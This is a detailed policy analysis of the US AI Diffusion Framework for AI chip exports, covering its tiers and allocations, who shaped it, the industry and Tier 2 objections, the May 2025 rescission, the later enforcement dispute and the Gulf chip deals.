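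The largest companies' advantage came mostly from BIS's decision to set the limits as percentages of each company's chips. BIS could have allowed every holder of universal status the same number of chips in each country, as it did for national status, and CoreWeave could then have placed as many in Malaysia as Microsoft. But a fixed number would not have ensured that most of a company's chips stayed in Tier 1. Percentages ensured this, and they also allowed companies with more chips to place more of them abroad. BIS must have realised that percentages would favour the largest companies, but that does not show it chose them for that reason.

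### Who shaped the rule

The claim that the hyperscalers wrote the rule has the least support. Patel and colleagues argue from the rule's content and likely effects, which can't show who drafted it.

Opponents of the rule complained instead that BIS had not consulted companies at all. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said officials had drafted it in secret without input from Congress or American companies, as Allen recounted on the CSIS podcast. Glueck made the same complaint. Both had an interest in making the process look bad, and the lack of a formal consultation does not rule out private conversations. Companies knew about the draft, since Oracle was attacking it in December. Winter-Levy describes a long and sometimes contentious process among government departments, in which the rule accumulated compromises and exceptions. Its requirements for model weights were lighter than leaked drafts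 had suggested, but that does not show who asked for the change.

Nvidia and Oracle, the companies known to have lobbied hard before the rule was published, opposed it. Public support came mainly from politicians and analysts who wanted a tougher policy on China, and from the AI developer Anthropic. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Fortune, Anthropic later asked for even tighter limits on chip imports by Tier 2 countries. Google asked for roughly the opposite in the same month, which is some evidence that Anthropic's position did not simply reflect the interests of Google and Amazon, both of which had invested in it.

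Lobbying records do not settle the matter. American companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying each quarter and which subjects they raise, but not what they ask for. Axios (2025) compiled figures for several of the companies:

| Company | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | not given | $4.3 million |
| Google | not given | $3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.3 million | $2.4 million |
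| Oracle | $2.1 million | $2.5 million |

These totals cover every subject, from antitrust to taxes. Spending in the last quarter of 2024 is more relevant to who influenced the rule, because BIS was finishing it then. Microsoft and Oracle spent nearly the same amount that quarter, although they later took quite different public positions.

Individual filings are a little more specific. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* quotes a filing in which Nvidia listed the framework by its document number. A *Lobbying Report* (2025) sent from a San Francisco address in July also lists the rule but doesn't indicate whether the lobbyists supported or opposed it. Neither filing indicates whether Microsoft, Amazon or Google supplied any of the text.

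Microsoft probably had some indirect influence. It was a party to the G42 deal, whose terms Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped to settle, and Allen described the framework as applying the logic of that deal to the whole world. Microsoft helped to give officials a model by working out an arrangement they liked. That is much less than writing the rule, and the officials had their own reasons for choosing that model.

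### Evidence from January to May 2025

If the rule was going to push customers towards the hyperscalers, early signs might have appeared as companies prepared to comply in the four months before BIS announced the rule's withdrawal.

The clearest sign that the rule may not have favoured Microsoft was its report that Tier 2 customers were nervous. If these customers doubted that even Microsoft could keep supplying them, they were unlikely to be turning to it for safety. But Microsoft was arguing for a change in the rule and had good reason to stress their worries. It did not name any project that it had cancelled or moved because of the limits, and it announced its Polish expansion while the limits were still due to take effect.

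Share prices offer little evidence of whether the rule favoured the largest American cloud companies. A draft had leaked before publication, so investors had already reacted to some of the news by 13 January. Later that month the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a capable, low-cost model, and in April the United States announced sweeping tariffs. Both moved technology shares far more than the rule is likely to have done. Allen noted that Nvidia, although it publicly opposed the rule, had not told investors to expect any loss of revenue. It was selling every chip it could get made, so a chip that the rule kept out of Malaysia could go to a buyer in Texas. A rule that mainly changes who gets the chips might therefore have a large effect on cloud companies without noticeably changing Nvidia's sales.

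Applications would be better evidence, but no company is known to have applied for either status. Companies could not tell whether the rule would survive. In February CSIS thought it more likely than not that the Trump administration would keep and expand it, while Microsoft and Google were asking the administration to change it. A data-centre owner in Johor therefore had good reason to wait before signing a long lease with a hyperscaler.

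The largest unknown is how quickly BIS would have approved national applicants. If approvals had taken a few months, Malaysian and Indian companies could have built clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips at home, and universal status would have been mainly a convenience for companies working in many countries. If approvals had taken two years, owners of half-empty data centres would have had to lease them to companies that could bring in chips, mostly American hyperscalers.

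## Objections from chip makers and Tier 2 countries, and the replies

Nvidia's objections to the framework had little to do with rivalry between cloud companies, because it could have sold chips to whichever company equipped a data centre in Johor. It wanted to sell to all of them, in any quantity. Tier 2 countries worried that even if foreign clouds offered them plenty of computing power, the US government would decide the terms and could cut off the supply.

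### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

In January 2025 Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that would squander America's technological lead. He also objected that it would control technology already common in gaming PCs. That objection was misleading because BIS had exempted gaming cards for buyers without Tier 3 links.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) argued in its April comment to BIS that the country allocations would push foreign customers towards other suppliers, even ones with less advanced and less secure technology. Finkle had not predicted that buyers would turn to Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, and the association mentioned the company only in a footnote, which cited news reports about a Huawei data centre in Egypt and Alibaba's cloud business abroad. The association's members earn more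 than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, so they had an interest in fewer export limits.

In the short run, American chip makers would have lost sales only if they could not sell the same chips elsewhere. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected them to lose some. He said on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the rule, that Western countries were short of data-centre space, so many of the chips meant for Malaysia could not have been installed elsewhere. Anthropic thought the chips themselves were scarce and would remain so for years. If Anthropic was right, the framework would have changed who bought Nvidia's chips but not how many it sold.

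Buyers could switch to Chinese chips only if Chinese companies had chips to export. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for RAND, said on the podcast that nobody had found a large data centre (the equivalent of 10,000 to 20,000 H100s) outside China running on Chinese-made chips. Lennart Heim had looked through a database of about 700 AI systems and found that, of the 260 with hardware listed, only two had used Huawei's Ascend 910 chips for training. Goodrich expected Tier 2 buyers who wanted to avoid licences to choose Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the framework did not restrict.

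Estimates of how many chips Huawei made in 2025 vary widely. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the Commerce Department put China's total at 200,000, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Stockpiled parts may explain some of the difference. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million unfinished Ascend chips from TSMC despite the export controls, and it could finish them only as fast as it found memory.

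The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so the gap in computing power is larger. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. McGuire, who wants to keep the export controls, had reached a similar result by a different method. Even assuming 800,000 chips in 2025, which he treated as an extreme case, he put Huawei at only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

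The framework's own limits give a sense of scale:

880,000 ÷ 49,900 ≈ 17.6

Huawei's entire output for 2026 would match the three-year allocations of about 18 Tier 2 countries, out of well over a hundred. Most of that output already had buyers in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company based its sales forecast for the year on orders from Chinese technology firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip maker, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026 but had trouble finding enough memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

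If Huawei exported a tenth of its output, it could supply 88,000 H100-equivalents, less than the combined allocations of two Tier 2 countries. That would be enough for a few prominent projects but not to replace Nvidia in Tier 2. In January 2025, Goodrich suggested that China might send a small number of its own chips to showcase projects abroad to claim that the framework was failing. At the end of the year, McGuire still found no evidence of a Chinese company owning and running a large AI cluster outside China. By September 2026, Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

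The argument is more persuasive over a longer period. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips, and Goodrich doubted that a company in Thailand, for example, could rewrite its software to run on Huawei's. Because switching is hard, customers are slow to leave Nvidia, but any who left would also be slow to return. Huawei could win customers without matching Nvidia's best chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, but the speed at which a chip reads its memory often matters most for running models. If Huawei's newest chip costs around $20,000, it may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

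Heim thought the most likely way for the rule to fail was for officials to assume that China's weakness would last. He wanted them to watch Chinese exports and adjust the limits. BIS had left itself room to do this by planning annual reviews and setting no allocations beyond 2027. According to Epoch AI's figures, Chinese supply would have been too small to undermine the framework before then.

### The split in the European single market

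The European Commission objected on the day the White House announced the rule. In a joint statement, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič argued that it was in America's interest for the EU to buy AI chips "without limitations". They described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States and a close partner on security, and said they would raise the matter with the incoming administration.

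The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate on 11 February, lists the 17 EU member states outside Tier 1, including Poland, Portugal and Malta. Members of the Parliament complained that this division threatened the single market and the EU's common approach to AI.

The EU's single market is supposed to let a company in Munich sell a server to Warsaw as easily as to Hamburg. But a German company that bought chips under the Tier 1 exception would have promised not to pass them to a company in Poland without BIS's permission. Because of the headquarters test, founders from Kraków who expected to need many chips would also have had a good reason to register and headquarter their company in Berlin.

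BIS did not explain why it had split the EU, but there is a reasonable case for doing so. Each member state's national authorities issue export licences and enforce the rules. Some may do this better than others, and a smuggler would look for the weakest. However, goods cross most borders within the EU without customs checks, so a smuggler could also have bought chips in a Tier 1 country and driven them to a Tier 2 one. The buyer's signed promise would have made this illegal but not much harder.

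Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports researchers' more immediate fear that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. The rule threatened new machines in Tier 2 countries, since the allocation did not count chips already there. A Polish team could still have used a supercomputer in Finland or Italy over the internet.

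### Owning computing power or renting it

*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, warned that the rule could set back Poland's digitalisation strategy for 2035. It predicted that Tier 2 countries might have to import the most advanced AI models and that leading Tier 1 companies would build fewer data centres in those countries. The second prediction looks doubtful for Poland, where Microsoft's planned expansion was far below its 7% limit. Polish companies that wanted to train their own large models had more reason to worry.

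The same allocation caused different problems in different countries. It came to roughly 5,500 H100-equivalents per million people in Switzerland, which has about 9 million people, and 34 in India, which has about 1.45 billion. Swiss buyers would probably have had enough for ordinary uses, but BIS had still ranked Switzerland below its neighbours France, Germany and Italy. India would have had too few chips. Much of Malaysia's planned capacity was for foreign tenants, so the allocation threatened an export industry more than Malaysians' own use of AI.

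Goodrich replied to complaints like these that the allocation was large. The fastest supercomputer in the United States, which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory uses to model nuclear weapons, had 44,000 AI chips, and any Tier 2 country could have built something of that size. Goodrich also argued that owning chips is often a poor use of public money, and thought Thailand would gain more by spending $5 billion on getting banks, hospitals and utilities to use AI than by building its own data centres. Sensitive personal data was a harder case because governments want to keep it at home, but a local data centre with validated status could store it.

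This is good economic advice for many countries, but it doesn't address a government's worry about being cut off. Heim acknowledged this risk when he compared rented computing power to the international banking system, which gives countries access that others can withdraw, and used the political scientists' term "weaponized interdependence". The power to withdraw access was an advantage for American officials but the main objection for the Indian government.

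Engineers in countries that only rent computing power from companies like Amazon might also learn less about running servers. Jordan Schneider, the host of the podcast, pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund with about 15 years' experience of running its own servers. One theory is that this experience helped DeepSeek train its models so cheaply. Heim acknowledged that the rule had drawbacks of this kind.

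The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) took the objection furthest, arguing that the rule implied a world order in which a few countries would dominate the rest. That is hard to reconcile with national status, under which a single Indian company could have had 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. But the company would have depended on an arrangement between India and the United States, so even the most generous option left the decision partly to the US government.

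### A rule from an administration's last week

The White House announced the framework on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump's inauguration. John Neuffer, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained of a major policy shift "rushed out the door days before a presidential transition" (Mobile World Live, *SIA chief slates latest US AI chip curbs*). CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, and four other trade associations had made a similar complaint in December, before they had seen the final text (CCIA, 2025).

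Goodrich recalled that in October 2023 BIS had asked companies how to prevent the diversion of chips, and had raised the idea of building controls into the chips. The industry's response was lukewarm. Companies therefore had a chance to propose something simpler, although BIS had asked about diversion in general, not about worldwide quotas. The timing also gave the incoming administration four months to change the rule before anyone had to comply.

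The association's more useful criticisms were about details. It wanted BIS to use the country groups already in the export regulations rather than create new ones. Poland, Switzerland and India were all in a group that the association described as low-risk, so this change would have dealt with several governments' complaints. It also asked BIS to define "headquartered", which the rule had not done even though it depended heavily on where companies had their headquarters. The association was wrong, however, to count more than twenty NATO members in Tier 2, as there were 19.

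Several other problems would have mattered in daily business:

- The exception for manufacturers covered making and storing chips but not repairing them, so a repair centre might have needed licences.
- Small orders could not go through distributors, even if the manufacturer knew who the final customer was.
- The small-order limit was fixed, while some manufacturers' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP in two years.

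The association also warned that BIS might count the same chip several times as it moved between countries during production. In its example, chips with 0.9 million TPP added 2.7 million to the countries' totals. The exception for manufacturers should have prevented most of this repeated counting, because imports under it did not use up any allocation. The association did not explain why the exception would fail.

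Goodrich's account of smuggling is a fair answer to the point about distributors. Goodrich cited reports that Nvidia had inspected a data centre to confirm that its chips were there, and that the owners packed everything up and shipped it away after the inspectors left. Knowing the customer at the time of sale was evidently not enough. BIS wanted a direct relationship with each buyer, although it asked for little more than a signed statement for small orders.

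Few disputed that BIS was short of staff. The association doubted that BIS could run the system while the new administration was cutting the federal workforce, and Goodrich was also unsure. Heim replied that universal status might reduce the number of licence applications. This is true for large companies building in the Gulf. But in India or Poland, where ordinary buyers had not needed licences before, every large order from a buyer without validated status would have added to BIS's work.

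### The letters from Congress

Seven Republican senators, led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to withdraw the rule. The other signatories were Roger Wicker, Thom Tillis, Markwayne Mullin, Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt and Tommy Tuberville. They sent the letter on Friday 11 April, and it became public the following Monday, according to Deccan Herald's *US Republican senators ask Trump administration to reject Biden's AI chip rule* (2025). The full text is in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published by Wicker's office.

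The senators wanted Lutnick to propose an alternative before companies had to comply on 15 May. They argued that Tier 2 buyers would turn to China's "unregulated, cheap substitutes" or develop their own technology, which American export law would not cover. They could not see why Israel was in Tier 2. They wrongly wrote that only the 18 partners would have access to American technology, then described how Tier 2 countries could buy it. They gave no figures for Chinese production, and later estimates suggest that the Chinese substitutes would have been in short supply.

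A group of House members took a slightly more flexible position in a 30 April letter to Lutnick, encouraging him either to withdraw the rule or to make fundamental changes to its structure (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025).

### What the defenders expected on smuggling

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (29 April 2025) was the fullest corporate defence of the rule. Anthropic argued that Chinese buyers were setting up shell companies in third countries faster than officials could identify them, and that a worldwide licence requirement would stop the buyers from moving to a country without one.

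Anthropic's examples vary in quality. One was a South Korean company that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China. At about $226 each, when an H100 cost around $25,000, these were clearly not advanced AI chips. South Korea was also in Tier 1, so under the framework the company could have kept buying chips without a licence by signing a false certification.

The other main example fits the argument better. According to Anthropic, prosecutors in Singapore, a Tier 2 country, alleged that local firms had run a $390 million scheme to supply DeepSeek with servers containing Nvidia chips. Anthropic valued a full small-order allowance at about $40 million, so smugglers avoiding licences would have needed roughly ten separate buyers to move the same amount in one year. They might have managed that, but BIS would have received a signed statement from each buyer and could have looked for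 connections between them.

Heim acknowledged that the framework would have done less about renting. He saw more promise in BIS's continuing checks on validated companies, but those checks would have been strictest for the biggest and most visible owners and weakest for shell companies making small purchases.

### Keeping AI clusters in the United States

The defenders also wanted to stop AI developers from moving their largest clusters abroad. Goodrich compared this risk to what had happened in chip manufacturing, where Asian governments had offered generous subsidies and the American share of production had fallen (from 40% in 1990 to 12%, according to Anthropic). He noted that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had more than a trillion dollars to spend, and feared that in ten years Americans would find their AI "in a desert", in countries friendly with Russia and China.

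Anthropic predicted that without controls the United States could become a net importer of computing power within three to five years. It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build at full speed both at home and abroad, and that every large cluster in the Gulf would therefore displace one in America.

The comparison with chip factories is imperfect, because American companies would still have owned many of the foreign clusters. The Semiconductor Industry Association also pointed out that the limits did nothing to make building at home easier. If the real constraint was a shortage of power and buildings in the West, as Patel thought, some clusters would have moved to Texas and others would never have been built. Schneider and Heim both said the rule should be accompanied by faster permits for American data centres and power lines. President Biden issued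 an order on this at about the same time as the rule.

Even critics of the framework gave this part some support. In July 2025, after Commerce had announced the withdrawal, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for a replacement that would keep most of the computing power for training frontier models in the United States and set strong security rules for data centres abroad. A statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2025) about their letter called the old rule "overly complicated and burdensome".

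### What the defenders would have changed

Anthropic asked for three main changes. First, countries with good data-centre security and export controls should be able to move up a tier, which would have given Poland a way to earn better treatment. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would agree to align their export controls with Washington's, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

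Second, Anthropic wanted BIS to lower the small-order limit of about 1,700 H100s. It did not propose a number and suggested that the four departments on the End-User Review Committee choose one. A lower limit would have made smuggling harder, but it would also have made it harder for a university or hospital group to place a large order. Third, Anthropic wanted BIS to get more money for enforcement. It wanted the rule to stay in force while officials made these changes, because it expected Chinese companies to use any delay to stockpile chips. Those companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted sales of that chip to China in April.

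Heim wanted to extend the framework's controls to the H20, because it was good at running models and developers were getting better results by letting models run for longer. But Goodrich expected reluctant Tier 2 buyers to choose the H20 over a Chinese chip. If BIS had restricted the H20 everywhere, Huawei would have had a better chance of winning those customers.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rule. It wrote that American AI developers, of which it was one, could not get enough computing power. A rule that kept more chips in the United States might have eased its own shortage, and would also have held back Chinese competitors. But the agreements Anthropic proposed would apparently have constrained two of its investors, Amazon and Google, in countries where universal status let them build without assurances from the host government. RAND sells neither chips nor cloud services.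 Its technology and security centre funds research from operating income and philanthropic gifts, according to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*.

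## The May 2025 withdrawal and the country deals that followed

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, on a Gulf tour during which American companies announced very large chip sales to the region. American law had required licences for chip exports to the Gulf since 2023 and still did, so access there now had to be negotiated. Ordinary buyers in Malaysia, India or Poland could again order as many chips as they could afford.

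### The announcement of 13 May

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), gave two main reasons for the withdrawal: the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, and the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia, Oracle and several Tier 2 governments had been making these complaints for months. BIS did not mention the charge that universal status favoured Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the new administration agreed with it.

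Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI technology with trusted countries. BIS said it would publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and issue a replacement "in the future", but gave no date for either. The law firm summary *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, from Reed Smith, therefore describes the announcement as a statement of intent. BIS's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2026), was narrower than the press release. BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the framework and replace them with something "more streamlined".

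BIS also issued three guidance documents that day, including one on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and issues guidance*, BIS considered three models (the 910B, 910C and 910D) likely to have been developed or made in breach of American export controls. General Prohibition 10 bars people of any nationality from a wide range of dealings in such goods, so a data centre in Egypt that installed Ascend chips could in principle face American penalties. BIS said in the first version of its press release that using the chips anywhere in the world broke the law. It soon softened this to a warning about risks, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records an updated release by 16 May.

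Critics had warned that the framework would drive Tier 2 buyers to Huawei. The administration responded by making Nvidia's chips easier to buy and Huawei's legally risky.

The second document covered training AI models for Chinese companies. Reed Smith explains that it relied on "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for an otherwise unrestricted transaction if the seller knows of a forbidden end use, such as weapons development. BIS warned cloud companies of possible consequences, but ordinary rentals to Chinese customers remained legal. The framework's restriction on renting out chips for frontier training lapsed with the rest of the rule.

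The third document advised companies on spotting buyers who might divert chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that exporters now had to do more checks but could work with countries that the framework would have restricted. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tougher controls on China, later judged the guidance less effective than the rule because the guidance contained no binding restrictions. That seems right about quantities. A careful seller might turn down a suspicious order for 50,000 chips, but the guidance set no order size above which sellers had to ask BIS.

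### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

The instruction to enforcement officials did not change the regulation itself, which BIS did not amend until November 2026. For those 18 months, the export regulations still required a licence or an exception to send a server to Toronto, and still gave Malaysia its allocation.

In practice, the rules were close to those of late 2024. The Malaysian cloud company in the earlier example could have bought its 20,000 H100-equivalents at once, without needing a licence, staying under a cap or handing over a customer list. The Polish company could equip a data centre in Frankfurt on the same terms as a German company. A hyperscaler had no regulatory advantage over either company, because universal status was valuable only as a way to avoid limits that its competitors faced.

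In the Gulf, validated status would still have been useful to an American cloud company, but BIS handled sales there by individual licence.

Companies also could not easily ignore the whole framework, because it contained some older controls that BIS had reorganised as well as new ones. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity throughout this period about parts of the framework that had codified or reinforced earlier guidance.

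### The dispute over buyers with Chinese parents

The most serious case of this was the 2023 headquarters test for companies with Chinese parents. It applied to the strongest chips, which the regulations label "a", and to a weaker class labelled "b". In January 2025 BIS moved the requirement for the strongest class out of its old paragraph and into the framework's new worldwide licence requirement, but left the requirement for the weaker class where it was.

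Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. The old paragraph no longer covered Nvidia's best chips, and the new one was part of a rule that BIS had told its officials not to enforce. On a literal reading, a Malaysian subsidiary of Tencent therefore needed a licence to buy the weaker chips but not the stronger ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected this reading a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated 31 May 2026. Exporters had asked whether BIS was still enforcing the 2023 requirement in places that had needed no licence before the framework, and BIS said it was. It argued that it had suspended only the framework's new requirements, and that this one was not new just because it had been moved from one paragraph to another.

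The 2025 press release supports both sides. In it, BIS complained about "new requirements", which fits its later explanation. But BIS also reported an instruction not to enforce the rule, which by then contained the requirement, and it mentioned no exceptions. BIS's reading is more sensible, because it is unlikely to have meant to free Chinese subsidiaries from the requirement on the day it warned the industry about diversion to China. It is less clear that a seller could have been expected to work this out from a press release.

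Chris McGuire, whose estimates of Huawei's output appeared earlier, worked on technology policy at the State Department under President Biden. He argued that Chinese companies had been buying the chips abroad, "very likely at scale", and that this was legal because BIS had never spelled out in its regulations what it was enforcing. Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* reports his remarks and adds that BIS did not answer inquiries. Lawyers did not necessarily agree that the purchases had been legal. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* treats the requirement as having been in force since 2023.

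The number of chips that went through the gap is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* reports a claim that hundreds of thousands did, and suggests that the gap could help explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. But Malaysia already had gigawatts of data centres under construction for tenants of many nationalities, so the rise alone is weak evidence of who owned the chips.

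The relief BIS offered in the same guidance is better evidence that some sales took place. BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using, storing or servicing chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* takes this to cover data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. BIS might have included the sentence as a precaution, but it would have had little reason to if it thought nobody had bought such chips. Holland & Knight (2026) linked the guidance to the wider uncertainty that followed the 2025 announcement.

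The gap also affected the cloud business. Under the framework, a Chinese company that wanted to use Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia would have had to rent them, often from an American cloud provider. While sellers believed the headquarters test was suspended, such a company could try to buy its own.

### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The main local companies in the Gulf agreements were G42 in Abu Dhabi, which had earlier cut its Chinese ties to get Nvidia chips, and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain* describes plans announced in May 2025 to supply hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Nvidia would send 18,000 GB300s to Humain, and the other American companies involved included Amazon, Google, IBM and Oracle. These deals were still only plans, and the chips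 needed licences.

For the Emirates, Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would allow imports of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies building there, such as Microsoft and Oracle. If all the chips were GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each, the yearly amounts would be

- 100,000 × 60,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 379,000 H100-equivalents for G42
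- 400,000 × 60,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 1.5 million H100-equivalents for American companies

G42's share for one year would have exceeded the framework's 2027 ceiling for national status, which was 320,000 in total. To place their first-year share of 400,000 GB300s in one country under the 7% limit, American companies would have needed a combined fleet of about 5.7 million GB300s.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services in the region. The best-known project, Stargate UAE, is a cluster with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. The Emirati company G42 says it is building the cluster for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank (G42, 2025). The partners named OpenAI and Oracle as the operators when they announced the project, so American companies run the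 computers on a site that G42 provides.

The first licences went to American companies. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licences in September for chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, or about 19,000 H100s measured by TPP. On 10 October, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that BIS had recently approved several billion dollars' worth of exports to American customers, including Oracle, under the May agreement.

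Approvals for the local companies followed on 19 November, while the Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. This could mean 35,000 each or in total. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) and Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* both interpret it as 35,000 each. On that reading, the $1 billion estimate in Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025) probably applies to each company's chips, at around $28,600 per chip.

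| Date | Recipient | What BIS or Commerce approved |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the Emirates | Chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s |
| By October 2025 | American customers including Oracle, in the Emirates | Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars |
| 19 November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| 19 November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| July 2026 | Eight American companies, in the Emirates | Advanced chips without individual licences |

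The October total may include Microsoft's licences, so the first two rows could overlap.

By the framework's standards, 35,000 GB300s was a lot:

35,000 × 60,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 133,000 H100-equivalents

This was more than two and a half times a whole country's allocation for 2025 to 2027. It was also above the ceiling for a company with national status, which was 100,000 at the end of 2025 and would not have risen above 133,000 until April 2026. But it was small compared with the companies' plans. At 72 chips and 130 kilowatts a rack, 35,000 GB300s draw about 63 megawatts, roughly 6% of Stargate UAE's planned capacity. Humain had spoken of deploying about 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. Both companies would have to seek US approval many more times, which gave the US government continuing leverage over them.

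Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that licences for Nvidia and the American chip maker Cerebras also required the Emirates to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on their own. The framework had called for security assurances from governments, but no financial commitments.

### Whether American companies remained the channel

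American companies largely received preference in the Emirates, though for the first year they had no formal status. Under the reported agreement, they were to receive four-fifths of the chips. They got their licences before G42 did, and the "several billion dollars" approved for them by October was well above the value of G42's first approval. In July 2026 BIS formalised this preference by listing eight American companies that needed no licence there.

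Companies beyond the three hyperscalers also benefited. Oracle, which had fought the framework, was one of the first companies licensed to build in the Emirates and an operator of the largest project there. The deals favored American companies with a project and good access to the administration, and the size of a company's domestic fleet mattered less than it would have under universal status.

The framework's designers had pictured American cloud companies hosting local customers. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, instead plans to host an American developer, Elon Musk's xAI, which would be the first customer of a 500-megawatt Saudi site. G42 is in a similar position with OpenAI, although American companies operate the machines.

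Newsio calls direct sales to state-backed companies a major reversal. They were a major reversal from what American officials had been willing to license before, but less of a change from the framework, under which G42 could have applied for national status. The November approvals mainly changed the procedure. BIS had published its conditions for national status, whereas the Commerce Department described G42's conditions only as "rigorous".

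In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a Middle East Institute memo, Soliman (2026) treats the approvals as an example of what he calls "compute diplomacy", in which Washington uses chips to build alliances. This can produce quick results for a country that has a trillion dollars to invest and is preparing for a president's visit. Kenya has neither advantage, but it probably didn't need them, because local cloud companies could buy chips directly, without going through an American provider, unless they were in a country to which chip exports had required licences before 2025.

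Negotiation was not especially slow either. Microsoft had its licences about four months after the May agreement, and G42 waited about six. A company with universal status would also have had to wait six months before the first chips reached a new data centre. The disadvantage of negotiating was that nobody could know in advance how long it would take or what the government would ask for.

Microsoft had an interest in both channels. In 2024, it announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). When G42 received its own chips, Microsoft's competitive position weakened slightly, but it benefited as a shareholder.

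### The American AI Exports Program

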